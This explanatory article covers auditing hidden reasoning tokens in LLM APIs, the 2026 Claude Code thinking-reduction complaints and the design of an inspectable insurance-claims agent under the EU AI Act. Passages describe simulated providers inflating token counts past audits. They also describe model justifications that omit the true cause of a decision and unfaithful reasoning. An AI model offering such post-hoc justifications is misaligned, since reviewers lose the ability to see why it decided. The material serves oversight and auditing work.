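A sample usage record in Anthropic's documentation lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking. At $50 per million output tokens, the output costs:

348 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0174

Of those 1.74 cents, 1.56 cents (90%) pay for reasoning whose full text the developer never sees. The other 36 tokens cost 0.18 cents. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real OpenAI response with a similar split. Asked about a ship's speed, o4-mini used 2,624 tokens for reasoning and 326 for its answer.

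If the provider in the first example had reported 412 thinking tokens instead of 312, the bill would have been 2.24 cents and the answer would have looked the same. Sending the request again would not verify the count, because the amount of reasoning varies widely on identical input, as ngrok's test of Gemini 4 Carbon showed.

Response time can rule out only large exaggerations of the number of reasoning tokens. If a model writes at most 100 tokens per second, a four-second reply can't contain 3,000 tokens written one after another. But several parallel passes could produce that many, and a dishonest provider could wait before replying. The size of the encrypted block is a closer guide to the reasoning's length, but the provider also makes the block and could pad it.

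Even visible text has no single correct token count. The word "strawberry" might be two tokens or three, depending on where the software splits it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that pricing by the token gives providers a financial incentive to report a split with more tokens, and proposes charging by the character instead. Customers could check that charge for an answer by counting its characters, but they can't do this for hidden reasoning because they never receive the text.

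Providers could therefore overcharge for hidden reasoning without customers noticing, though this doesn't show that any of them do. The researchers who tested the audits below simulated dishonest providers using open-weight models and public datasets, and none caught OpenAI, Anthropic or Google inflating a hidden token count.

### Committing to tokens nobody sees

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, proposed an audit in which a trusted third party checks the count without reading most of the reasoning. For a response with 4,096 reasoning tokens, it would work like this:

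1. The provider cuts the reasoning into 16 blocks of 256 tokens. It runs every token and every block through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The auditor chooses the embedding model.
2. The provider hashes the numbers for each token, producing a short code that would change if the numbers did. It then hashes the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code remains. The auditor receives this code, called the root. The provider can no longer change a token without the root failing to match.
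3. A customer who doubts the bill picks about 30% of the blocks, here five, and a tenth of the tokens in each, about 130 in all.
4. The provider sends the embeddings for those tokens and blocks, with the codes needed to recompute the root. If it had billed for 5,000 tokens, it could not produce a valid entry for token 4,500.
5. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This step is there to catch a provider that commits to genuine reasoning plus filler.
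6. If the scores are too low, the customer picks another block. If the blocks run out before the response passes, the auditor flags it, and the customer can ask the provider to show the reasoning.

The team tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 in medicine, programming, mathematics and general subjects. When fake tokens outnumbered genuine ones three to one, the better version of the audit caught 94.7% of padded responses on average. It caught only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains less from small additions. That is true for one response, but a provider could still earn a lot of money by padding millions of responses this way.

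Unpadded reasoning can also fail the relevance checks. The network that compares blocks with the answer misclassified about 12% of unpadded examples, and the one that compares tokens with their block misclassified about 17%. Reasoning models explore and then abandon approaches that may have little to do with the final answer. The repeated sampling in step 6 protects honest providers from some of these errors, but it also gives padded responses more chances to pass.

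CoIn requires the provider's cooperation from the first step and exposes some of what the provider wants to hide. With blocks of 256 tokens, an audit of an honest response reveals the embeddings of about 38% of the blocks. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the text from these embeddings, they recovered much of its meaning but little of its wording.

### Predicting the length from the answer

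Wang and colleagues tried to avoid handling the hidden text at all. Their method, PALACE, trains a small language model to read a prompt and an answer and estimate how many reasoning tokens came between them. In training, a prediction ŷ of a true length y earns:

reward = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)

A prediction of 2,400 tokens scores 0.8 when the true length is 3,000. In use, a classifier first identifies the subject of the prompt and picks a version of the model trained for that subject. PALACE flags the response if the reported token count is too far from the prediction.

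In one test, 63.81% of the predictions fell within 33% of the true length, while the simpler methods stayed below 50%. More than a third of the predictions missed by a wider margin, so the method is too inaccurate for disputing an individual bill. Part of the error is unavoidable because length varies between runs. ngrok's runs at medium effort used 222 to 485 tokens, so a prediction of 350, near the middle of that range, would have been 58% too high for the shortest run.

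A customer with thousands of requests could compare the total estimate with the total bill, since random errors would largely cancel. A consistent bias would remain, and the training data could introduce one. PALACE needs training examples of prompts and answers with known reasoning lengths, and only the provider of a closed model has these.

### Evidence from the party under audit

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, took the role of a dishonest provider and attacked both methods. They beat CoIn by repeating genuine blocks of reasoning, which worked because a copy of a relevant block is as relevant as the original. The most effective version of the attack inflated the token count by 1,469% on average, which would turn a correct $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569.

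The attackers tampered with the training data that the provider supplies to PALACE, which raised its estimates for chosen responses by 247% on average. Wordier answers alone raised the estimates by about 30%.

Hoque and colleagues also attacked a statistical test from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares reported token counts with expected ones and accumulates the differences until the evidence of misreporting is strong enough. The test applies to reasoning that the customer can read. They still inflated the total by 50.85% without detection, because small under-reports on most responses offset large over-reports on a few. Showing customers the reasoning therefore doesn't prevent overbilling by itself, although they could catch a provider that invented whole pages.

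The three attacks worked because each audit checks a stand-in for the token count, such as relevance or a plausible length, and the provider controls much of the evidence. Changing the audit can make cheating harder. When the auditor chose CoIn's scoring network only after the provider had committed to its tokens, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. But any false report that still looks plausible passes.

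A stronger check would tie the token count to the computation that produced the tokens. Some processors have a protected area that could count tokens and sign a receipt that the provider cannot alter. Hoque and colleagues point out that this verifies the count for visible text, but a provider could still feed padded reasoning into the protected area and get a valid receipt for it. To prevent this, the receipt would also have to cover the model's computation.

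### Proving a random sample

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed an audit of that kind in *IMMACULATE*. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes its model without revealing it. An auditor then sends requests that look like any other customer's. After answering, the provider has to prove mathematically that the committed model produced the responses.

Such proofs take a lot of computation, and rounding errors can make the same model give slightly different results on different hardware. Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by auditing only a sample. To allow for rounding, the provider proves how far the numbers behind each token were from those the exact model would have computed. A cheaper model or invented tokens should cause larger differences than rounding does.

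The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the check detects only 1% of the responses it cheated on. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. For a 95% chance of exposing it at least once, the auditor needs:

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

That number does not grow with the provider's traffic, and the prototype slowed the service by only about 1%. But detecting a provider that cheated on 1% of requests would take about 30,000. The method also assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests, and it works only if the provider agrees to take part.

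### Tokens the model really wrote

A token count can be accurate and still be too high if the provider makes the model write more than necessary. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that providers have an incentive to choose the amount of computation strategically, since they decide how much to use and customers pay for it. A proof that the model wrote every token would not show whether all of them were needed.

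*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of visible text that can detect whether a reseller has secretly told a model to write at length. The auditor sends 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a request that lengthens the answer. If the request has an unusually small effect, this suggests that something had already made the model less likely to stop writing. On four open-weight models, the test detected manipulation about 85% of the time on average, with false alarms below 2%.

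The researchers then tested 15 third-party services that offer OpenAI models, and the audit flagged seven. Chen and colleagues state that this does not prove manipulation. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while the four that advertised the older GPT-4o-mini all scored zero, so the newer models may just respond less to a request for longer answers. Running the test on the same models through OpenAI's own interface would help distinguish this from manipulation.

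Chen and colleagues also cite an audit of commercial gateways, companies that resell access to models, which found undisclosed model changes and billing deviations of up to 62.8%. This is better evidence of a real problem, but it doesn't show that the providers themselves miscount reasoning.

Customers who pay a flat monthly fee have the opposite worry, that the model will think too little. A provider that charges by the token earns more when the model thinks longer, but under a subscription every extra token costs the provider money. Many Claude Code users had subscriptions in early 2026, and they made this complaint about the model.

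### The Claude Code complaint

The main evidence came from a report that Claude wrote from one heavy user's logs. benvanik (2026) posted it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, while InfoQ (2026) attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo. The logs covered 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April 2026, with 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls.

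Of those thinking blocks, 7,146 contained readable text as well as the encrypted signature. In these, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so signature length accounted for about 94% of the variation in text length. Claude could therefore use the signatures to estimate the length of the missing text in the other 10,725 blocks.

The estimated median fell 73%, from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to about 600 after 12 March. The model read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it much more often.

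This table lists the estimates alongside Anthropic's changes. The dates of those changes come from Anthropic and its staff, except for the date the text disappeared, which comes from the user's logs.

| Date in 2026 | Change or event | Estimated median thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | Baseline | About 2,200 characters |
| 9 February | Claude Opus 4.6 arrives with adaptive thinking as the default | – |
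| Late February | – | About 720 |
| 3 or 4 March | Claude Code's default effort drops from high to medium | About 560 (1 to 5 March) |
| 5 to 12 March | Thinking text gradually disappears from the logs | About 600 from 12 March |
| 26 March | A bug starts to delete earlier reasoning in some sessions | – |
| 7 April | Default effort returns to high | Logs have ended |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug | – |
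| 16 to 20 April | An instruction tells Claude to write less | – |

According to the report, the loss of visible thinking "correlates precisely" with worse work. It included requests for Anthropic to disclose any limits on thinking, sell a tier with guaranteed deep thinking, and report the number of thinking tokens in each response.

### Anthropic's explanations

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News on 6 April, under the name bcherny. Cherny wrote that hiding the text changed only the display, not how much the model thought, and made responses faster because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries. Cherny attributed the fall in February and early March to adaptive thinking and the lower default effort. Anthropic had announced the lower default in a message inside Claude Code, and users could reverse it.

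Some users had already set the effort to high and still got bad results. Cherny read transcripts from one of them and confirmed that every request had used high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This pointed to adaptive thinking allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and Cherny suggested turning it off for the time being. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the user who had sent the transcripts still saw similarly poor results.

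By late April, Fortune (2026) was reporting that power users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On 23 April the company published its findings in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which named three causes:

- **Lower default effort, 4 March to 7 April.** Anthropic had wanted to prevent very long waits, and its tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium. It called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Most users had kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.
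- **Lost reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude continued to act without knowing why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated deletions also bypassed the prompt cache, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.
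- **A limit on words, 16 to 20 April.** Claude Code's system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models and that its developer interface (API) was unaffected. It reset usage limits for all subscribers. Its tests had missed the faults partly because many staff used different builds from those the public used. An unrelated change to how thinking was displayed had also hidden the memory bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that these came from the software around the models.

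### What the logs could establish

The readable text in the user's logs was a summary, as it always is with Opus 4.6, and Cherny's reply also described it as one. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes discovering this after opening a log and finding only a 600-character signature. The 0.971 correlation is therefore between the size of the encrypted block and the length of the summary Anthropic returned. The 2,200-character figure does not measure how much the model thought.

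The relative fall is more reliable, because the signature holds the full reasoning. The report's hourly figures show that it counted about 2.65 signature characters as one character of text, so the median signature was about 5,800 characters long in the baseline period and about 1,600 later. If every signature contained 500 characters of other data, the reasoning would have shrunk by about 80% instead of 73%. A change in the signature's format could distort the estimate in either direction. But most of the fall came before 5 March, when the logs still contained the text, so the signatures are not the only evidence for it.

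However, the median block could get shorter without Claude thinking less per task, because adaptive thinking lets it reason between tool calls. If a task that once had one block of 2,200 characters now had four of 600, the median would fall by 73% while the total rose slightly. The report gives no totals per task, but the drop in files read suggests that more changed than how Claude divided its reasoning.

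The logs also aren't enough to isolate the cause. The baseline ended the day before Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking launched, so the comparison is probably between different models as well as different settings. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. To separate these causes, someone would have had to run the same tasks on both models with the same settings.

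In these logs, the estimated length of the thinking did not decline further when its text was hidden. The median was about 560 characters just before the text disappeared and about 600 afterwards. Hiding the text did make a decline harder for users to notice, but the figures fit Cherny's account that it was a change to the display.

The report's own numbers undermine some of its other claims. It inferred that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to demand, because signature lengths varied more from hour to hour after the text disappeared. The median signature in the best hour had been 2.6 times as long as in the worst, and it became 8.8 times as long. But the new best hour had only 13 blocks and the next best only 50, and without those two hours the ratio is 2.6 again. The report also estimated that the monthly cost of the user's work at standard prices rose from $345 to $42,121. But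 it lists 5,608 prompts for February and only 1,498 requests to the model, and each prompt needs at least one request. Its records for February must be incomplete, which makes the rise look larger than it was.

Anthropic's postmortem also doesn't explain why the user's ratio of files read to edits began to fall in mid-February, since the first of its three causes dates from 4 March. The memory bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs, and the word limit came after they ended. Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, and Cherny had suspected it in at least some bad sessions, but the postmortem neither lists it as a cause nor rules it out. Adaptive thinking was also available to API customers, but the postmortem's statement about the API covers only the three faults it names.

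Anthropic's usage records now include the number of thinking tokens, as the report had requested. The field counts the raw reasoning, so developers no longer have to estimate it from a summary or a signature. When a response arrives in pieces, only the last update includes the count, so software that stops reading early will miss it. With this field, the Claude Code user could have added up the thinking for each task and seen whether the total had fallen or Claude had only split it into smaller blocks. Anthropic still supplies the number, and customers cannot verify it independently.

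## Building an inspectable system on a model with hidden reasoning

Token counts and response times can show that a model has changed, but not whether it decided a particular case correctly. Anyone who has to approve the model's decisions needs evidence to check, and the developer can supply much of it without the hidden reasoning. The developer's own software chooses the model's input, runs its tools and handles its output, and can record all of this.

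An insurer might use an agent to sort home-insurance claims into "pay", "reject" and "refer to a person", and require a reviewer to approve every rejection. One customer claims €3,400 for a kitchen floor ruined by water from a pipe joint. The policy covers leaks unless they lasted more than 14 days, and the customer pays the first €250 of any loss. The agent recommends rejecting the claim.

### What the reviewer needs to see

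The reviewer needs to know what evidence the agent relied on, which rule it applied and what it did. The developer could provide a record like this one:

| Question | Entry for this claim | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence supports the rejection? | Plumber's report, page 2: the joint had dripped "for a couple of weeks" | The model's output; code found the quotation on that page |
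| Which rule applies? | Clause 4.2: no cover for leaks of more than 14 days | The model chose the clause; code copied its wording from the policy |
| What did the agent do? | Opened the policy, the plumber's report and a call-centre note, but not the photographs | The developer's log of tool calls |
| How much is at stake? | €3,400 − €250 = €3,150 | Code |

The reviewer can see from this record that "a couple of weeks" doesn't establish more than 14 days, and that the agent never opened the photographs, which might show how old the damage is. Either is a good reason to send the claim back.

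The raw reasoning might contain something that this record lacks. For example, the call-centre note might have described the customer as evasive, which made the model more likely to reject the claim. An auditor checking whether the agent treats customers fairly would need to know that, because it helped cause the decision. The reviewer mainly needs to know whether the evidence supports the decision, and the description of the customer doesn't settle whether the policy covers the leak. A rejection can be correct under the policy even if the model reached it for a bad reason.

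### Moving the plan into the developer's code

A developer could give the agent the whole file and ask for a verdict, in which case the model plans the work out of sight. Alternatively, the developer's code can set the plan and call the model only for the steps that need judgement:

1. The code fetches the policy that was in force on the day of the damage and every document in the claim file, including the photographs.
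2. The model extracts the facts, such as the cause of the leak and how long it lasted, and quotes a passage for each.
3. The code checks that each passage appears in the document.
4. The model compares the facts with each relevant clause and marks its conditions as met, not met or unclear.
5. The code calculates the payment and sorts the claim. Anything unclear goes to a person.

Developers can no longer force a tool call on the newest Claude models, but this plan doesn't need one because the code does the lookup itself.

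The code's log shows which steps ran and in what order, but not what happened within steps 2 and 4, where the model's reasoning is still hidden. In step 2, for example, the model might decide that the customer is dishonest and extract only the facts that count against them. The developer can remove one cause of this by leaving the call-centre note out of the input for that step. This is more reliable than telling the model to ignore the note, because a note the model never receives can't influence it.

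A fixed plan works badly on claims that the developer didn't foresee, such as one for a storm that damaged the roof and burst a pipe, where different policy clauses cover the two kinds of damage. Errors can also build up across steps. If a plan has five model calls and each is independently right 98% of the time, all five are right only about 90% of the time, so the checks between steps have to catch some of the mistakes.

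Those checks are easier if the model returns *typed outputs*, meaning data in fixed fields with a limited set of allowed values. In step 2, the "cause" field could accept only "sudden", "gradual" or "unclear", and the "duration" field only a number of days or a blank. Anthropic's sample code for Claude Fable 5.1 gets typed output by defining a tool with one required text field and no others allowed, and enforces that format with the "strict" option.

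A call can have the right form and still contain false information. For example, a duration of 21 days passes the check even if no document mentions it. A badly chosen set of allowed values can also cause errors, since a model that has to pick "sudden" or "gradual" will pick one even when the file supports neither. The strict option is also unavailable on Claude Fable models to organizations that manage their own encryption keys, as an insurer might. Anthropic tells these organizations to rely on the instruction alone, so their own code has to check the form of each call.

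### Checking the evidence and the result

The tool log is the most reliable part of the record because the developer's software writes it, not the model. It proves which documents the agent received and when, so a reviewer can tell if the agent cites the photographs without having opened them. But it doesn't prove that the agent used the documents it received. It also doesn't cover tools that run on the provider's servers unless the provider returns their results in readable form.

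The log should also record the conditions under which the model worked. If an application changes Claude's thinking setting between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's server turns thinking off for that request without returning an error, so the developer can detect the change only by checking the response for a thinking block. On OpenAI's interface, a field in each response shows whether the model could use its reasoning from earlier turns or only from the current one. An insurer that stores these details with each claim can later find every claim the agent handled without its usual reasoning.

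A few lines of code can check a quotation by searching the document for the exact words. A match proves that the passage exists, but not that it supports the conclusion or that nothing else in the file contradicts it. Page 3 of the plumber's report might say, for example, that the joint had been dry until the day before. To check whether the passage supports the conclusion, someone who hasn't seen the verdict, or another model, can read only the passage and the statement "the leak lasted more than 14 days" and judge whether one supports the other. Here the answer should be "unclear". To find contradictory evidence, the checker needs the whole file.

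In an independent check, a second model decides each claim from the documents without seeing the agent's decision. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the second model disagrees with it on 40 of those and on 95 of the 950 it got right. People then have to review 135 claims, and 10 mistakes still get through. The second model will catch fewer mistakes if it tends to misread the same clauses as the first, so a model from a different provider is a better choice. Agreement between the two is evidence that the decision is right, but doesn't show how either model reached it.

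Reviewers can check the agent's overall accuracy by deciding a random sample of claims themselves before seeing its recommendations. If they find no mistakes by the agent in 300 sampled claims, its error rate is probably below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making none (0.99³⁰⁰). The estimate applies to the usual mix of claims, so the agent could still fail badly on a rare kind that hardly appears in the sample.

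### Why a justification is not a record of the reasoning

The developer can also ask the model to justify its decision to the reviewer. With Claude, the developer should ask for the evidence and the rule, because asking for the model's internal reasoning may trigger a refusal. The model might reply that the plumber reported the leak had lasted a couple of weeks, that clause 4.2 excludes leaks of more than 14 days, and that it therefore recommends rejection.

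This text is useful because it puts the argument in one place and the reviewer can check every statement against the file. But the model wrote it for a particular reader after reaching the decision, and nothing in the process ensures that it reflects what caused the decision. If the decision depended on the call-centre note, the model could write the same justification without any false statements, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect the note's influence.

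The hint tests in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggest that such omissions are common, but they used test questions, and the rate could be quite different for justifications of insurance claims. A fluent justification may also make reviewers too trusting, as reasoning summaries did in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues.

A developer can find out what influences decisions without reading any reasoning, by changing one thing in the file and running the claim again. Because a model's output varies between runs, each version needs several attempts. Suppose the agent rejects the claim in 14 of 20 runs with the call-centre note and in 4 of 20 without it. The standard error, which measures how much a difference like this varies by chance, is:

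√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.14

The rejection rate differs by 0.5, or about 3.7 standard errors, so the note almost certainly affects the decision. If the justifications never mention the note, they omit a cause. The same method works for a customer's name, age or postcode. It finds only the influences that someone thinks to test, and testing details one at a time may miss two that matter only in combination.

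### Detecting a silent change

The results of all these tests may no longer apply if the provider changes how the model behaves. To detect a change, the developer can regularly run a fixed set of prompts and compare the number of thinking tokens. For the claims agent, the set could consist of old claims with their documents and saved tool results, so that an update to the policy database isn't mistaken for a change in the model. The developer also has to keep the same model, effort setting and output cap.

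Take a set of 200 prompts that uses an average of 2,000 thinking tokens per prompt, with a standard deviation of 1,500. The standard error of the difference between the averages of two independent runs is:

1,500 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 150 tokens

A fall in the average from 2,000 to 1,500 is 500 / 150 ≈ 3.3 standard errors. A change that large would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, the thinking for one run of the set costs $20.

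The alarm threshold matters because the developer repeats the test. With weekly comparisons and an alarm at two standard errors (300 tokens), chance alone would cause two or three false alarms a year. With an alarm at 3.3 standard errors, there would be about one every 20 years.

This calculation treats the two runs as if they used different prompts. Since they use the same ones, the developer can compare each prompt's token counts across the two runs, which removes the variation between easy and hard claims. Suppose the standard deviation is 1,200 tokens between prompts and 900 between repeated runs of one prompt, which combine to give the original 1,500 (1,200² + 900² = 1,500²). The standard error of the paired comparison depends only on the variation between repeated runs and is 90 tokens, so the same fall of 500 is 5.6 standard errors.

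The test can still miss important changes:

- **Changes to a few prompts.** If the thinking halves on only 10 of the 200 claims, the overall average falls by about 50 tokens, which is well within the normal variation.
- **Changes in quality.** A model can think for just as long and reason worse.
- **Faults in long sessions.** The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in Claude Code affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a set of single prompts would not have caught it.
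- **False counts.** The provider supplies the number of tokens, and the developer can't verify it.

A fall in thinking tokens is not necessarily bad, because the model may have learned to decide the same claims with less work. The developer should therefore also compare its decisions with the known outcomes. Accuracy is a slower signal, since a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% between two independent runs of 200 claims is only about 1.9 standard errors. A change in token count can prompt the developer to look more closely before enough wrong decisions accumulate to show up in the accuracy figures.

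### Using a model with readable reasoning

An insurer could avoid much of this work by running an open-weight model on its own servers. The insurer could then read and store the raw reasoning, search it for personal data and delete what it should not keep. The model would also change only if the insurer replaced it, which would remove the main reason for the fixed prompt set.

OpenAI intends the raw reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models for analysis and safety research by the people who run the models (*How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, 2025). It advises them not to show this reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. It recommends instead showing users a summary from a model that filters out harmful content. For the claims agent, this would keep customers from reading the insurer's rules for spotting fraud,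 while the insurer's auditors could still read all of the reasoning.

The same guide tells developers to drop old reasoning from the conversation once the model gives its final answer. They have to keep it while the model is still using tools, because gpt-oss can make tool calls as part of its reasoning. An insurer that wants an audit trail therefore needs to save the reasoning somewhere else before its software drops it.

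Storing the reasoning is easier than reading it. At 2,000 tokens per claim, 1,000 claims a day would produce about 1.5 million words, so people could read the reasoning only for disputed claims and would have to leave the rest to software. The reasoning may also be unfaithful, and Young's tests found that the degree of unfaithfulness varied widely between open-weight models. The insurer would still need to test whether the call-centre note affects decisions, though the reasoning might suggest what to test.

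The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

| Model | Score on 3 December 2026 | First closed model to reach that score | Lag on 3 December |
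|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Other estimates are similar or longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. An insurer's files are private too, so the longer estimate may be a better guide to how these models would do on its claims.

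Even an eight-month lag may not matter for sorting claims about leaking pipes. On Raschka's figures, Ergo now matches the closed model that led in June. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that developers will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, and sorting claims is that kind of work. The insurer can test this by running both models on a few hundred claims it has already closed. If the open-weight model is right 94% of the time and the closed one 96%, choosing the open-weight model would give the insurer readable reasoning and a model that stays the same, but also 20 more mistakes per 1,000 claims, some of which the other checks would catch.

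Running a large model also takes expensive hardware and staff to maintain it. The insurer could instead use Kimi through Moonshot's own interface, where output costs $10 per million tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) used this interface to save the model's reasoning to a file with a single command. But the insurer would then be sending its customers' files to an outside company, which could change the model without telling the insurer.

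Some developers may want a closed model to make the decisions and an open-weight model to check them. The checker's reasoning can help a reviewer understand why the two models disagree, but it isn't evidence of how the closed model reached its decision.

### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act uses some of the terms differently. It calls an insurer that uses an AI system a *deployer*. The system's *provider* is the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even if the underlying model comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. An insurer that builds its own claims agent is therefore both its provider and its deployer.

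The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, so they probably don't apply to the claims agent. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Lehtmets (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on the list on 19 May 2026. Another law firm, William Fry, reads the draft as excluding systems that an insurer uses solely to manage claims. If a health insurer also used the agent's findings to set premiums, the agent would probably count as high-risk.

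An app that screens job applicants is much more clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a recruitment tool as high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, even if a recruiter can override it. A tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt.

The table lists the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind. It follows the text of the Act as published by the European Commission (*Article 14* and *Article 26*) and the Future of Life Institute (*Article 12* and *Article 86*).

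| Subject | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and identify risks | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The system must let overseers understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | 2 December 2027 |
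| Duties of deployers (Article 26) | Assign competent overseers with real authority, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | On request, explain the system's role in a harmful decision and the main elements of that decision | 2 August 2026 |

None of these articles requires a deployer to obtain or keep the model's raw reasoning. Article 12 describes logs as records of events, which a log of steps, documents and tool calls can provide. Article 86 concerns the decision and the system's part in it, not how the model reached its output. Article 14 doesn't mention reasoning, and reading it would not guarantee that overseers interpret an output correctly, though someone could argue that they can't do so without it.

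A record like the one for the kitchen floor would help a deployer meet these duties, but the deployer also has to show that a person actually oversaw the system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart is not enough. As evidence, it lists a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the conditions that trigger an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

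In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules in the first three rows to the dates shown. It also largely exempts older systems. For example, a private company's recruitment tool already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

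The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August. But that right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much a rejected job applicant can demand before then. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has separate rules for decisions made solely by automated means. Those rules could matter to the insurer even if its claims agent is not high-risk, for example if the insurer stopped sending rejections to a reviewer.
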